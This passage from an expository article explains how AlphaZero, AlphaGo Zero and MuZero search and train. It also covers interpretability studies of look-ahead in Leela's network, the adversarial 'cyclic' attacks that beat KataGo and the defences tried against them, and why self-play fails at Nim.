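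The training loop also needs variety, or it would keep playing the same moves. For the first 30 moves of a training game, AlphaGo Zero picks each move at random, with probability proportional to its visit count. It also mixes random noise into the policy at the root, with a weight of one quarter, so that the search can still try moves to which the network gives a very low probability.

*MiniZero* (Wu, Guei and colleagues, 2023) points out that AlphaZero's search can fail to improve on the network unless it tries every move at the root. With few simulations, a good move may get no visits, and training then pushes its probability toward zero. A later variant, Gumbel AlphaZero, chooses moves at the root differently to guarantee an improvement, and it can learn well with as few as two simulations per move. In the paper's tests on Othello and small-board Go, more simulations still generally led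 to stronger play.

### What the search is maximising

DeepMind's researchers had chosen the selection rule because it worked. Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization*, showed that it also approximately solves a well-defined problem. In regularised policy optimisation, a program looks for move probabilities with a high expected value but pays a penalty for departing from a given policy. Here the given policy is the network's, and the search approximately maximises

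Σ Q(a) · y(a) − λ · Σ P(a) · log( P(a) / y(a) )

over all possible sets of move probabilities y. The first sum is the expected value of a move drawn from y. The second is a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and it is zero when y equals P. The weight of the penalty is

λ = c · √N / (N + number of legal moves)

which shrinks as the visits accumulate. With few simulations, the search therefore stays close to the network's policy. With many, its own averages decide.

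*Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (2026) points out that all moves get the same total under the selection rule at the best y. The rule leads there because the search visits the move with the highest total, and each visit lowers that move's total. In the example, the best probabilities after 16 simulations are about 35% for A and 65% for B. A had received ten of the 16 visits, which was too many, so the search turned to B. After 800 simulations, the best probabilities are 76% and 24%, which match the visit counts of 611 and 189.

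The match is exact only as the number of simulations grows without limit. With few simulations, visit counts only crudely approximate the best probabilities, and Grill and colleagues recommend calculating those probabilities directly and training the network on them. Other penalties lead to other selection rules. According to *Provably Efficient Long-Horizon Exploration in Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2024), a penalty based on a different measure of distance gives the kind of upper confidence bound that MCTS used before it had policy networks.

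More precisely, according to this result, the engine chooses moves to maximise the predicted outcome of the game, but with a bias toward moves that earlier searches favoured. This bias weakens the longer the engine searches.

### How much the search adds

DeepMind rated the 40-day version of AlphaGo Zero with and without search. The version without search played the move with the highest policy probability. The other programs in the table had five seconds per move.

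| Program | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero with search | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo, version that beat Lee Sedol | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo, version that beat Fan Hui | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | 3,055 |

Search adds about 2,130 Elo points to the strength of AlphaGo Zero's network. By the Elo formula, the network alone would win about one game in 211,000 against the full engine. The gap is too large to measure directly, and the estimate depends on games among programs of intermediate strength, so it is only a rough guide.

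Even without search, the network is a strong player, rated only 89 points below the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui, which used search. But its strength also comes from search, because every move it learned to imitate was chosen by a search. The 2,130 points measure what search adds during play, in addition to its contribution in training.

### AlphaZero's results

AlphaZero applies AlphaGo Zero's method to chess and shogi as well as Go. It predicts the expected result instead of the probability of winning, because chess and shogi games can be drawn. It does not use the symmetry of the Go board, which AlphaGo Zero used to turn each training position into eight. It also updates a single network continuously, whereas AlphaGo Zero replaced its best network only when a new one beat it by a clear margin.

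*A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) is the peer-reviewed account of AlphaZero, published in *Science*. The team trained a separate network for each game, with the same design and nearly the same settings for all three. Self-play ran on 5,000 first-generation TPUs, and training ran on 16 second-generation TPUs.

| Game | Training time | Opponent | AlphaZero's result |
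|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 9 hours | Stockfish, 2016 TCEC champion | 155 wins, 839 draws, 6 losses |
| Shogi | 12 hours | Elmo, 2017 world computer champion | Won 91.2% of games |
| Go | 13 days | AlphaGo Zero | Won 61% of games |

AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training, which used 20,000 hours of computing across the self-play chips, or more than two years' work for a single chip. In the Go match, AlphaZero played a version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for the same number of steps, not the stronger version trained for 40 days.

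AlphaZero scored 57% in the chess match, which included 839 draws. That score corresponds to a lead of about 52 Elo points, a smaller difference in strength than the wins and losses alone suggest.

AlphaZero searched 60,000 positions a second in both chess and shogi, compared with 60 million for Stockfish in chess and 25 million for Elmo in shogi. It could search so few because its policy kept the search on promising moves and its value output scored positions well. It still won the match against Stockfish with a tenth of its opponent's thinking time, and it won 46% of its games against Elmo with a hundredth. The position counts understate AlphaZero's computation, because each position requires a pass through a large network. AlphaZero ran on four TPUs and 44 processor cores, whereas Stockfish and Elmo had 44 cores and could not use TPUs.

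### The dispute over the first chess match

The first evidence that AlphaZero was better than Stockfish was a 100-game match reported in the 2017 preprint. AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. Each engine had exactly one minute per move, and Stockfish ran on 64 processor threads with a 1 GB transposition table.

These conditions probably hurt Stockfish. In a normal tournament, an engine can save time on easy moves and spend it on hard ones, but a fixed minute per move makes that impossible. The table was also small for such a fast program. At the preprint's reported speed of 70 million positions a second, Stockfish searched over 4 billion positions per move. The table had only about a quarter of a byte for each position, so it could hold only a small fraction of the results.

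DeepMind had also run the match itself, and VentureBeat notes that the claims had not yet been peer reviewed. The *Science* paper came out a year later, after months of revisions. In *AlphaZero paper published in journal Science*, a thread on a Go forum, Uberdude (2018) hoped that the paper's new match against Stockfish would be a better test than the last one.

AlphaZero and Stockfish played 1,000 games, in which each side had three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move. Stockfish had the same number of processor cores as in the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC). DeepMind ran further matches against a newer development version of Stockfish, against Stockfish with a strong opening book, and from the TCEC's opening positions, and AlphaZero won every match.

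AlphaZero was the stronger player in both matches, but its lead in the main rematch was about half the 100 Elo points implied by its 64% score in the first. The critics may well have been right that the original conditions exaggerated its advantage, though several things changed between the two matches and the first was short.

"A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go through self-play" concludes only that the result calls into question the belief that alpha-beta is inherently better for chess. The result doesn't show that alpha-beta is inherently worse, and Stockfish has since won several TCEC finals against Leela Chess Zero.

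### What programmers still give AlphaZero

AlphaZero has no opening book, no endgame tables, no values for the pieces and no human games. But it does not discover the rules. Programmers supply an exact environment model, which tells the search:

- which moves are legal in a position;
- which position follows each move;
- when the game is over;
- who won, or whether the game is a draw.

Silver and colleagues list further knowledge used by the program in the preprint. The network's input and output have the grid shape of the board. The input includes facts that the position of the pieces doesn't show, such as whether a player may still castle and how often a position has occurred. In chess, the output represents 4,672 moves, based on how the pieces move, and the program sets the probability of illegal moves to zero. The programmers also adjust the random noise in training to the typical number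 of legal moves, and end very long chess and shogi games as draws.

Silver and colleagues report that the exact format of the inputs and outputs matters little. When they replaced the grid of chess moves with a plain list, AlphaZero learned slightly more slowly but ended up almost as strong. The four items listed earlier, however, are necessary. The search needs the first two to get from one position to the next, and without the others, neither the search nor the training would have anything to maximise.

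The last item also defines AlphaZero's objective. A win counts as +1 no matter how many moves it takes or how many pieces are left, so AlphaZero gets no extra reward for winning quickly or by a large margin.

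## What the trained networks know and what they get wrong

AlphaGo Zero's network was a strong Go player even without search. It may only have learned a huge number of patterns that tend to go with good moves, or it may also look ahead to some extent during the single pass that turns a position into move probabilities. Researchers have studied this mainly in chess, because anyone can download the networks of Leela Chess Zero and inspect what happens in each layer.

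### Grandmaster-level chess without search

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained a network to predict the results of Stockfish's search without doing any search of its own. They took 10 million human games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish 16 evaluate each legal move in each position for 50 milliseconds. This produced 15.3 billion estimates of the chance of winning, which would have taken a single copy of Stockfish about 24 years.

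The largest network was a transformer, the design behind large language models, with 270 million weights. It learned to predict Stockfish's estimate for a given move in a given position. To choose a move, the program ran the network once for each legal move and played the one with the highest prediction, without examining any of the opponent's replies.

The program reached a blitz rating of 2895 against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level, but only 2299 against other programs. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that people resign lost positions that a program would play on, that programs punish tactical mistakes more severely, and that the two groups play each other too rarely for their ratings to be comparable. They also ran a tournament among programs and tested each one on 10,000 puzzles:

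| Program | Search | Tournament Elo | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruoss and colleagues' network | None | 2299 | 95.4% |
| AlphaZero's policy | None | 1777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero | 400 simulations | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela's policy | None | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela | 400 simulations | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish 16 | 50 ms for each legal move | 2711 | 99.8% |

Memorisation can't explain the puzzle score, because only 1.33% of the puzzle positions were in the training data. But the network finished 412 Elo points behind the version of Stockfish that had supplied its training data, which corresponds to an expected score of about 8.5% against that version. Searching with 400 simulations added 566 points to Leela's policy and 693 to AlphaZero's. These comparisons are rough, since the programs differ in their inputs and training.

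The network had trouble finishing games it had already won. If several moves all had a winning chance near 100%, nothing made it choose the quickest checkmate or stick to one plan. For the games on Lichess, the team therefore had the program play the move Stockfish ranked highest among the network's five best whenever all five scored above 99% and Stockfish confirmed this. The Lichess ratings thus partly reflect search, but only in positions that were already won.

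Some moves that networks choose without search look planned, though the moves alone don't show how the network chose them. In one position that Monroe and Chalmers describe, their network advances a pawn to trap a white rook if White has a pawn on b2, but doesn't advance it if the b2 pawn is missing. In another, it finds a long king march from a famous game by grandmaster Nigel Short.

### Looking ahead inside Leela's network

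In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues examined the inside of Leela's policy network with the search switched off. The network is a 15-layer transformer. Each layer has a separate set of numbers, called activations, for each of the 64 squares. Components called attention heads carry information between squares.

The researchers started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles and kept about 22,500 that Leela's network solved and a weaker network did not. In one puzzle, White sacrifices a knight on g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. If the network looks ahead, it should represent the rook move, which comes two plies after the knight move, and that representation should affect the probability it assigns to the knight move.

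They tested this with activation patching:

1. They ran the network on the original puzzle.
2. They changed a small detail of the position, such as a single piece, and ran the network again. They picked changes that strongly affected Leela's choice but barely affected the weaker network's.
3. They repeated the first run, but replaced the activations of one square in one layer with those from the altered position.
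4. They measured how much less likely the correct move became.

In the tenth layer, replacing the activations on the square where the third ply would land had an effect large enough, on average, to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Apart from the altered square and the first move's destination, replacing the activations on the most sensitive remaining square would have reduced it only to about 37%.

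One attention head, labelled L12H12, often carries information from the third ply's square back to the first ply's. Jenner and colleagues set that connection to zero and left about 1.5 million others in place. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, this lowered the correct move's odds by enough to turn a probability of 50% into 18% or less. Removing the head's other 4,095 connections together had much less effect. Other heads connect squares that are a knight's, bishop's or rook's move apart, and they seem to help work out what a piece could do after reaching the third ply's square.

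The team also trained a probe, a small separate model that predicts a particular fact from the network's activations. It predicted the destination of the third ply with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on a copy of the network with random weights. A probe can find information that a network never uses, so the patching and the severed connection are the stronger evidence.

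The puzzles are unusual chess positions. In 83% of them, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece, compared with 47% before filtering. The effects are weaker in the other puzzles. The experiments also followed only one line of play, so they could not show whether the network compares alternatives.

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) tested whether the same network looks further ahead and considers alternative lines. Patching the fifth ply's square often affected the network's output as well. Probes could recover some information about the seventh ply, the player's fourth move, but with low accuracy. Cruz also collected 609 puzzles with two roughly equal first moves. Disrupting the third ply of one line often made the network more likely to choose the first move of the other,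 as expected if it compares the two lines.

The mechanism depended heavily on the kind of position. L12H12 mattered most when the opponent captured on the square the player had just moved to, especially when checkmate followed, and it responded to this pattern at several depths. Cruz concludes that the experiments cannot distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

In some tactical positions, Leela's network represents a later move and uses it to choose the current one, so the engine looks ahead within its network as well as in its explicit search. Neither study found a game tree or anything like minimax inside the network, or showed how much the network looks ahead in quiet positions. Ruoss and colleagues' network resembles Leela's in design and strength and might do something similar, but Jenner and colleagues did not test it.

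### When the network ignores its own solution

The network may find a good continuation without choosing it. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read out move probabilities after each of the network's 15 layers, as if the later layers had added nothing. In a tournament, the version that stopped after the sixth layer had an Elo rating of 993, compared with 1670 for the version that stopped after the fourteenth and 2268 for the complete network.

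Although the complete network was much stronger, its earlier layers sometimes solved puzzles that its final output got wrong. Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 of these "forgotten puzzles". Most of the correct moves were checks or captures, and 87% of the puzzles involved a sacrifice. In 68% of them, the network chose a quiet move instead.

The look-ahead still seemed to work in these puzzles. The third ply's square had an unusually large effect, the connection in L12H12 still mattered, and a probe could predict the third ply with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles. In 97% of the forgotten puzzles, Leela's value output was higher for the position after the correct move than for the position after the move the policy chose.

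The researchers suspected that the last layers had learned a general preference for safe play, meaning a protected king and few enemy threats. To test this, they shifted the activations to give less weight to the opponent's threats. The network then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change fixed 519 failures and caused 129 new ones, raising the share of correct solutions from 88.6% to about 92.4%.

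The experiment is good evidence that excessive caution causes many of these errors. It does not identify the exact mechanism, and Sandmann and colleagues ran their causal tests on only one network. Caution is probably useful in most games, since the last layer greatly improves the network's play overall.

The training objective does not seem to be the cause. When the team ran Leela's self-play search on the forgotten puzzles, the correct move received 93% of the visits on average. Training on these positions would therefore have pushed the network toward the solution, but they probably never came up in training. With enough search, the full engine also finds the right move during play, though the network's low probability for that move slows the search.

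### Human concepts in AlphaZero's network

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, trained each probe to predict a human chess concept from AlphaZero's internal activations at different stages of its training.

Many of the concepts became accurately predictable, even though AlphaZero had never seen a human game and nothing in its training rewarded human-like play. This happened around the time its opening play was developing quickly. The results suggest that self-play rediscovers much of what people know about chess, but a successful probe does not prove that the network uses a concept the way a person would.

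In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched AlphaZero's activations for concepts that people did not already have. They kept the candidates that they could teach to another AI program and that were more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human ones. They then made puzzles from positions that illustrated each concept.

Four of the world's top grandmasters tried puzzles based on concepts found in AlphaZero's network, studied its solutions, and then did better on new puzzles based on the same concepts. The study shows that people can learn something from the network, but four players are too few to show how reliably such teaching works. The method also looked for one concept at a time, whereas a real plan may combine several.

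### The cyclic attack on KataGo

Superhuman networks can also lack knowledge that amateurs have. KataGo is a leading open-source Go engine trained by self-play in the style of AlphaZero. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a second program purely to beat it. This adversary played its training games against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. Its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, but it could not read or change the network's weights.

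The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early. In Go, the game ends when both players pass, and the adversary also passed when it was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. The adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo without search. After the researchers added a rule that prevented premature passes, the adversary lost all 1,000 games of a new test.

The second adversary exploited a more serious weakness. In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by filling the last empty point next to it. The adversary led KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group, then captured the whole group.

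KataGo's network misjudges whether the ring of stones is in danger, though a person would see the threat in time to save it. For most of the game, the network estimates KataGo's chance of winning at more than 99%. This estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture, when nothing can save the group.

At 4,096 visits (roughly equivalent to simulations) per move, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players, yet the adversary won 973 of 1,000 games against it. At 10 million visits per move, which takes over an hour even on high-end consumer hardware, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games. More search made KataGo harder to beat, but even a very large search can fail to correct a wrong evaluation, as it can when Stockfish misjudges a fortress.

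The adversary loses to human amateurs, so it beats KataGo by exploiting a specific gap in KataGo's knowledge rather than by playing better Go in general.

Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on the team, learned the trick by studying the adversary's games. Playing without help from a program, he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on an online server. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, which would normally make a professional almost certain to win against any opponent. Other people have since used the same idea against several Go engines.

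### Attempts to repair the weakness

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from positions with such rings. This is a form of adversarial training, in which a network practises on examples of an attack. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against a new KataGo network that used only 32 visits. But when Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against the improved networks, it won 47% of 400 games against KataGo using 4,096 visits.

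In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences more systematically. The first was KataGo's own continued training on ring positions. The second was nine rounds of training in which KataGo trained against the latest adversary and the adversary then trained against the new KataGo. For the third, the team trained a Go engine with a different kind of network.

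The third defence tested an explanation from KataGo's developer. KataGo used a convolutional network, which builds its evaluation of the board from small neighbourhoods. The developer thought the network might have learned a local method for deciding whether a group will survive, and that this method failed on large groups. Tseng and colleagues replaced the network with a vision transformer, which has no built-in emphasis on neighbouring points. The new engine reached the level of top human players but was still vulnerable to the ring.

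The best-known results against KataGo and the defended engines are these:

| Engine under attack | Visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Engine with a vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

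The 27% figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, an account of the project by the research institute FAR.AI. A different adversary played the later network, so the rise to 56% doesn't mean that KataGo got worse between December and May.

The defences did make attacks harder. One attacker won 81% of its games against the network trained over nine rounds at 512 visits, but only 4% at 4,096 visits. Networks also learned to resist any particular attack with fairly little training. They remained vulnerable to attacks that slightly changed the shape of the ring or the stones inside it, though a person would handle these variations as easily as the original.

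Tseng and colleagues also found an attack that involves no ring. In it, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones, expecting to capture one back, but a rule against repeating earlier positions forbids the recapture. This "gift attack" won 91% of games at 512 visits against the December 2023 network, though deeper search by KataGo weakened it more than it weakened the ring attacks.

A commenter on the forum post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* suggested that KataGo might have one or two faults that more training could remove, or so many that a new adversary could always find another. The results of later experiments fall between these two possibilities. Most of the effective attacks are variations on the ring, but the defences have not removed even that weakness.

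The newest KataGo network in these tests is from May 2024, so the tests can't show whether KataGo in 2026 would withstand a newly trained attacker.

### Why self-play fails at Nim

In Nim, the difficulty comes from the game's basic structure. Two players take turns removing counters from heaps. A player may take any number of counters from one heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. A short calculation gives perfect play: write the size of each heap in binary and count the ones in each column. With heaps of 3, 4 and 5, this gives:

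| Heap | Fours | Twos | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Number of ones | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The player to move can win if any column contains an odd number of ones. Here the twos column does. Taking two counters from the heap of 3 leaves 1, 4 and 5, which makes every column even. Any move the opponent makes will leave at least one column odd, and the first player can make every column even again each time until no counters are left.

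In *Impartial Games*, Zhou and Riis (2022) trained an AlphaZero-style program on Nim. It learned to play well only with fewer than 10 heaps, although they would have expected such a program to handle more than 50. On larger boards, its policy often gave the search no useful guidance, and its value output predicted the winner no better than chance. Adjusting the training settings made little difference.

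They attribute this to parity, which is whether a number is odd or even. Changing a single binary digit reverses the answer, and if one heap is hidden, the others give no indication of who is winning. In chess or Go, part of the board usually gives some evidence about the whole, so a network can start with rough judgements and refine them. It can't do this with parity, because a rough judgement of parity is no better than a guess.

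This breaks the self-play loop. Search can solve positions near the end of a Nim game, but in larger positions the network's random guidance leads to bad play. The results of those games then often give the wrong winner for earlier positions. Even a modest number of wrong results can prevent a network from learning parity, so neither the network nor the search improves.

Zhou and Riis tested their own program, and a different network or training method might do better. But the result shows that AlphaZero's method can fail at a game with simple rules and a known, easily computed solution.

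### What "superhuman" means for these engines

Zhou and Riis distinguish two levels of mastery. A champion gets the best possible result from the normal starting position against any opponent, perhaps by steering the game toward positions it handles well. An expert finds the best move in every position that legal play can reach.

Suppose a game of Nim starts with one heap of two counters and 100 heaps of one. A program can memorise the winning first move, which is to remove the heap of two, without being able to tell whether the number of remaining heaps is odd or even. It needs that ability to choose well in the positions that can arise later.

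Leela has gaps of this kind in chess. In a game against Stockfish 12, it missed a forced checkmate in five moves because its policy gave too little probability to the first move. It still hadn't found the mate after searching more than a million positions. Zhou and Riis say an alpha-beta engine would normally find it almost at once.

KataGo does not meet even the strict definition of a champion, because the cyclic adversary usually beats it from an ordinary empty board using only legal moves. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* disputes the word "superhuman" because strong human players can beat the best Go engines. In normal games, however, the same engines easily beat the best professionals.

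"Superhuman" still fairly describes an engine's usual results, but it means that the engine is stronger than people in the kinds of positions its training reaches, not in every position. Self-play reaches a great many positions, but both players have the same habits. Tseng and colleagues suggest that playing only against an equally strong opponent that chooses moves the same way may discourage exploration, so the engine rarely faces a strategy that neither side would try.

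The size of this problem may differ from game to game. Wang and colleagues attacked only Go engines, which they caution may be unusually vulnerable.

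## Replacing the rules with a learned model: MuZero

When KataGo misjudges a position under the cyclic attack, its search still places every stone correctly, because hand-coded rules generate each new position. The network's mistakes affect only which moves the engine examines and how it scores the resulting positions. MuZero replaces those rules in its search with a neural network that learns from experience what each move leads to.

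DeepMind wanted a program that could plan even where nobody can write down the exact rules. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes two approaches to reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from rewards. Model-free programs learn directly which actions lead to rewards. They held the records on Atari video games but were far behind in chess and Go. Model-based programs learn to predict their environment and use the predictions to plan. Most of them tried to predict whole screen images or reconstruct the true state of the game, which used most of the model's capacity on details that might not matter for choosing an action.

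MuZero's model predicts only the three quantities its search uses: the policy, the value and the reward, which is the points earned by the last action. Schrittwieser and colleagues name value prediction networks, published in 2017, as perhaps the closest precursor. These networks also planned with a learned model trained to predict rewards accurately, but they had no policy to guide the search.

### The three functions

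The model consists of three neural networks, which the researchers call functions:

- The representation function, h, turns recent observations of the game into a hidden state, s₀, which is a block of numbers.
- The dynamics function, g, takes a hidden state and an action, and produces the next hidden state and a predicted reward.
- The prediction function, f, takes a hidden state and produces a policy and a value, like AlphaZero's network.

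In symbols, with o for observations, a for actions, r for predicted rewards, p for policies and v for values:

s₀ = h(o₁, …, oₜ)

rₖ, sₖ = g(sₖ₋₁, aₖ)

pₖ, vₖ = f(sₖ)

The subscript k counts imagined actions from the current position. The search runs h only once per move, at the root, and uses g and f for everything below it.

| Game | What h receives | Size of the hidden state |
|---|---|---|
| Go | The last 8 board positions | 19 × 19 × 256 = 92,416 numbers |
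| Shogi | The last 8 board positions | 9 × 9 × 256 = 20,736 numbers |
| Chess | The last 100 board positions | 8 × 8 × 256 = 16,384 numbers |
| Atari | The last 32 colour frames and the action before each | 6 × 6 × 256 = 9,216 numbers |

For Atari, the hidden state is 128 times smaller than the input. For Go, it is far larger than a description of the 361-point board, which leaves plenty of room for what the network has already worked out about the position. In chess, MuZero needs a longer history of board positions than AlphaZero used because its network has to predict draws correctly, including those under the fifty-move rule.

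MuZero also has to encode the action in a form that the network g can process. In Go, it uses a grid of zeros with a single 1 where the stone goes. In chess, it uses eight grids, which mark the square the piece leaves, the square it moves to, whether that second square is on the board, and what a pawn becomes if it promotes. It needs the third of these because the chess moves it chooses from include some that would take a piece off the board.

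### One search, with no board in it

Suppose MuZero is playing White and it is the first move of a chess game.

1. The representation function turns the starting position into s₀. The prediction function turns s₀ into a value and a probability for every move on the list. The program removes the illegal moves and rescales the rest.
2. The first simulation uses the same kind of selection rule as AlphaZero. Say it picks the pawn move from e2 to e4. The dynamics function receives s₀ and the code for this move, and it produces s₁.
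3. The prediction function turns s₁ into a value and a set of probabilities for Black's replies. The search stores s₁ in the tree and carries the value back to the root, as in AlphaZero.
4. The second simulation might pick the same pawn move and then Black's reply from e7 to e5. It looks up s₁ instead of computing it again, applies g to s₁ and the reply, and gets s₂.
5. After 800 simulations, the program chooses a move according to the visit counts.

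An AlphaZero search would have a chessboard at each of these points, with pawns on e4 and e5 after the second simulation. After that simulation, MuZero instead has s₂, which is 16,384 numbers between 0 and 1. The program never turns s₂ back into a board, and training doesn't require that this be possible. Given an illegal move, such as a rook moving through a pawn, g would still return a hidden state. The search avoids such moves only because the policy gives them a very low probability.

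MuZero uses its hidden states for only one search. After it moves and the opponent replies, h computes a new hidden state from the real board. An error in s₂ can lead to a bad move but does not carry over to the next search.

Each simulation calls g and f at most once, so the amount of computation is of the same order as in AlphaZero. The larger changes to the search concern rewards. A chess game has one result, at the end, whereas an Atari game can award points at any moment, so MuZero adds the predicted rewards along a path to the value at its end. It must also handle scores of any size. In *MuZero Intuition* (2020), Julian Schrittwieser, the paper's first author, notes that the highest possible total is 21 in Pong and over a million in Atlantis. With raw Atlantis scores, the bonus in the selection rule would be negligible, so the search rescales the averages using the lowest and highest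 found in the tree so far. If those are 200 and 600, a move with an average of 500 counts as (500 − 200) / (600 − 200) = 0.75.

### Training on five imagined steps

MuZero plays games with its current network and stores them. For each position, it keeps the observation, the action it took, the reward that followed, the share of visits each action received (π) and the search's own estimate of the value (ν). Training then works as follows:

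1. The program picks a position from a stored game and runs h on the real observations up to that point.
2. It applies g five times, using the next five actions from the stored game.
3. It runs f on all six hidden states, the first one and the five that g produced.
4. It compares the predictions with what the stored game contains at the same six points, and adjusts the weights of all three functions together to reduce the error.

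Counting k from the chosen position, the loss is

loss = Σ policy error(πₖ, pₖ) + Σ value error(zₖ, vₖ) + Σ reward error(uₖ, rₖ) + b · ‖θ‖²

where u is a reward that the game really gave, z is the target for the value, and the last term, with b as its constant, is the same penalty on large weights as in AlphaGo Zero's loss. The first two sums run from k = 0 to K and the third from k = 1 to K, because no action comes before the first hidden state. The researchers set K to 5, so an Atari example has six policy errors, six value errors and five reward errors.

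With K = 0 and no rewards, this would be AlphaZero's loss. The later terms train g. At k = 3, the target policy comes from a search that MuZero ran on the real position three moves later. The model receives only the earlier position and the three moves, so it can match that policy only if g retains the relevant effects of those moves. No term compares a hidden state with a board or a screen. If the value at k = 5 is wrong, the correction passes back through all five applications of g and into h.

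In chess, shogi and Go, z is the result of the game, as in AlphaZero. There are no rewards before the end of the game, so MuZero omits the reward error, and the dynamics function learns the effects of moves entirely from the policy and value errors.

Atari games can last half an hour, so MuZero doesn't wait for the end. It adds the rewards from the next n steps to the search's estimate of what comes afterwards:

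z₀ = u₁ + γ · u₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹ · uₙ + γⁿ · νₙ

The discount, γ, is slightly below 1 and makes later rewards count for less. Suppose the next two rewards are 0 and 1, the discount is 0.9 and the search value after two steps is 2. Then

z₀ = 0 + 0.9 × 1 + 0.9² × 2 = 0.9 + 1.62 = 2.52

The 0 and the 1 are facts about the game, but the 2 is an estimate from MuZero's own search. Part of the target may therefore be wrong, and the estimate improves only as the network does. In the Atari experiments, n was 10 and the discount was 0.997. With that discount, a point scored 1,000 actions from now, or little more than a minute of play, counts for about 5% of a point scored immediately.

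This also changes the objective. AlphaZero maximises the expected result of the game, while MuZero in Atari maximises the expected total of discounted points, whether or not a person would consider those points the aim of the game.

For Atari, MuZero compresses large scores before it learns from them. It replaces a score x with sign(x)(√(|x| + 1) − 1) + 0.001x. A score of 99 becomes 9.1 and a score of 9,999 becomes 109, so the network can handle both without the larger one dominating training.

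### Results in chess, shogi and Go

The team trained MuZero separately for each game, using 1,000 of Google's third-generation TPUs for self-play and 16 for training. They then rated it against AlphaZero, giving both programs 800 simulations per move. MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go.

The result in Go is surprising because AlphaZero had the exact rules and a bigger network for each position, with 20 blocks of layers compared with 16 in each of MuZero's representation and dynamics functions. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that MuZero may be storing computation in the tree. AlphaZero's network processes every board from scratch, whereas the dynamics function g starts from a hidden state that earlier calls have already processed, so each further step could deepen the analysis.

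MuZero doesn't always match AlphaZero. Wu and colleagues trained both on a much smaller scale than DeepMind did, with three blocks, 200 simulations per move and 600,000 games of self-play. The two were about equally strong in Go on a nine-by-nine board, but AlphaZero was clearly stronger in Othello. One Othello move can flip pieces all over the board, and Wu and colleagues think this may make it harder for the dynamics function to learn what follows from a move. Training at DeepMind's vastly larger scale might have closed the gap in Othello, but MuZero's equality with AlphaZero was found in three games and can't be assumed for others.

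### Results on Atari

Atari was the harder test of the learned model, since h receives only images and past actions. Researchers compare programs on 57 games using a normalised score, on which random play gets 0% and a human tester gets 100%:

normalised score = (program − random) / (human − random)

In Ms. Pac-Man, random play scores 307, the human tester 6,952 and MuZero 243,401. That gives 243,094 / 6,645, or about 3,659%.

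| Program | Learned model | Frames of play per game | Median score | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2D2 | No | 37.5 billion | 1,921% | 4,025% |
| MuZero | Yes | 20 billion | 2,041% | 4,999% |
| LASER | No | 200 million | 431% | not reported |
| MuZero Reanalyze | Yes | 200 million | 731% | 2,169% |

In 2019, MuZero beat R2D2, the previous record holder, in 42 of the 57 games. It also beat SimPLe, the best earlier program with a learned model, in all 36 games on which SimPLe had results.

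MuZero Reanalyze is a version of MuZero that learns more from less play. It reruns the search on stored games with the latest network and trains on the improved policies, leaving the recorded observations, actions and rewards unchanged. Because the search uses the learned model, this requires no new frames of play.

MuZero's median score is only about 6% higher than R2D2's, and individual scores vary a lot from one training run to another. In the *Nature* version of the paper, *Mastering Atari, Go, chess and shogi by planning with a learned model*, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2020) repeated the training ten times on each of five games. In Q*bert, the ten runs averaged 237,394 points with a standard deviation of 193,266. The score used in the main comparison was 72,276, far below R2D2's 408,850. In Gravitar, too, the main score was below the average of the ten runs. The evidence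 that MuZero was at least as good as the best model-free programs is strong, but a comparison on any single game may depend on a lucky or unlucky run.

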